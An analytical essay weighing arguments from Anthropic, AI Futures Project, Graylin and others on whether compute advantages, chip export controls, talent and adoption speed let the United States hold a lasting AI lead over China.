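Anthropic and AI Futures Project both think compute will soon matter more than past evidence suggests. Labs find better methods by running experiments, and a lab with more compute can run more of them. As models take over more of the research, a lab with more compute can also run more AI researchers, so the country that starts ahead extends its lead.

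Anthropic's 2028 paper describes two scenarios. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, stops distillation, and promotes American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. When an American lab releases a major advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Washington does little, and Chinese models stay a few months behind. Chinese labs use American models in their research. Beijing spreads AI through its economy and army faster than the United States does, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI around the world from data centres full of older chips.

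The paper gives little basis for the figure of 12 to 24 months. It argues that the gap has stayed small only because of two leaks, and that plugging them would let it grow closer to the difference in compute. This is plausible and fits the one-to-two-year estimates above. But the leaks through papers, job changes and ordinary use of public models would remain.

AI Futures Project models a case in which AI increases a lab's research workforce a thousandfold, with every AI as good as the best human researchers. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast because all those researchers share the same chips for their experiments. The group concludes that China's possible twofold to fourfold advantage in human talent "barely even registers".

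That conclusion is too strong. If a workforce 1,000 times as large makes progress 25 times as fast, and speed scales as a constant power of workforce size, that power is about 0.47. Four times the talent would then make progress 1.9 times as fast, and twice the talent 1.4 times. This wouldn't cancel a large lead in compute, but it would still matter. The group's better reply is that the United States recruits from the whole world, so it isn't clear that China has more talent.

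A faster pace would make even a short lead important. If progress ran at 25 times today's speed, a six-month lead would equal twelve and a half years of progress at today's pace. Whether the follower stayed only six months behind would depend on what it could still copy. If Chinese labs could use the best American models for research, both countries would speed up together.

So far, the American lead in months shows no sign of compounding. Chinese models were at least as close to American ones in mid-2026 as they had been on average since 2023, even though the American share of compute has been rising. Anthropic can answer that the leaks hid the effect and that models have only recently begun to do much of the research. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that the argument depends on a change still to come.

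AI Futures Project expects the critical period to come in 2027 and 2028, before China can make many advanced chips, but it concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI's rapid self-improvement doesn't begin until the 2030s. It thinks loose enforcement of chip controls would let the US lead shrink to near zero by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve it to 2035 and beyond. The loose-enforcement forecast seems too pessimistic about compute, since in the base case above China would have to import more than 180 million H100e by 2030 to catch up. It could still be right about models, where the US lead has always been smaller.

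Other writers question whether a lead would last even then. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take self-reinforcing progress seriously. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But they also cite sceptics who expect espionage to erase any advantage, or who point out that even very good ideas must still go through procurement and production. They think China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to start.

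### No finish line, and the value of adoption

Graylin's main objection is that AI has no threshold at which one country wins for good. He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years and that software is much harder to contain than enriched uranium. By his estimate, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington was tightening its controls. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) similarly argues against sacrificing safety rules for speed, citing a gap in scores that fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

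Anthropic agrees that the contest has no finish line. Its argument requires only that a lead of a year or two brings lasting benefits, such as stronger cyber defences or influence over the rules. The nuclear comparison doesn't settle whether it does, because a country with its first bomb can deter an enemy with a much larger arsenal, but a company with last year's AI may lose its customers to one with this year's. Graylin is right if AI at some point becomes good enough for most purposes, so that further improvement matters less, while Anthropic is right if each advance makes more important uses possible than the last did.

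The figures on falling gaps are also weaker evidence than Graylin and Abiri suggest. Bloomberg's average gap of 10 to 15 percent is later than Abiri's 2 percent, which doesn't fit a steady decline, and each figure depends on the tests used. The gap also narrowed while Chinese labs could still smuggle or rent American chips, so the narrowing is better evidence of what happens under leaky chip controls than under tight ones.

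Graylin thinks a country's lead in AI depends on how widely it uses the technology. He says Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American models of similar quality. In April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, were Chinese. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users. DW also says "good enough" open models are widely used across Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices.

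Anthropic replies that large companies still prefer closed American models. Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much revenue as American ones, which seems to support this, but if they charge a tenth of the price, that revenue could represent just as much use. OpenRouter's data isn't decisive either, because its customers are developers who shop around, and many businesses buy directly from a lab.

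Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow." China accepts a lag of one or two years in models and spends about a decade catching up in chips. Meanwhile, it puts AI into factories, drones and robots faster than the United States can. The strategy makes sense if AI improves steadily, but it would fail if American models began to improve themselves rapidly during that decade. Alexander thinks that Chinese leaders mostly don't expect this.

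The two views fit together once adoption has a delay of its own:

lead in use = lead in models + Chinese adoption delay − American adoption delay

Graylin reports that the US military can take over 12 months to certify a model for secret work, and that planners of recent operations in Iran reportedly used a model 20 months old. If the American delay is 12 months and the Chinese delay is, for illustration, 4 months, a six-month American lead in models would leave China two months ahead in military use, while an 18-month lead would keep the United States ten months ahead. Anthropic agrees that adoption matters, and lists domestic adoption as a separate front on which China could make up for less intelligent models. When the lead in models is small, faster certification could help the United States as much as having many more chips.

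Wide adoption also takes compute, because a model uses some for every answer. Small open-weight models avoid much of this problem, since customers can run them on their own computers and even phones. Large numbers of agents working around the clock can't run that way, so China's chip shortage would limit their adoption as well as research.
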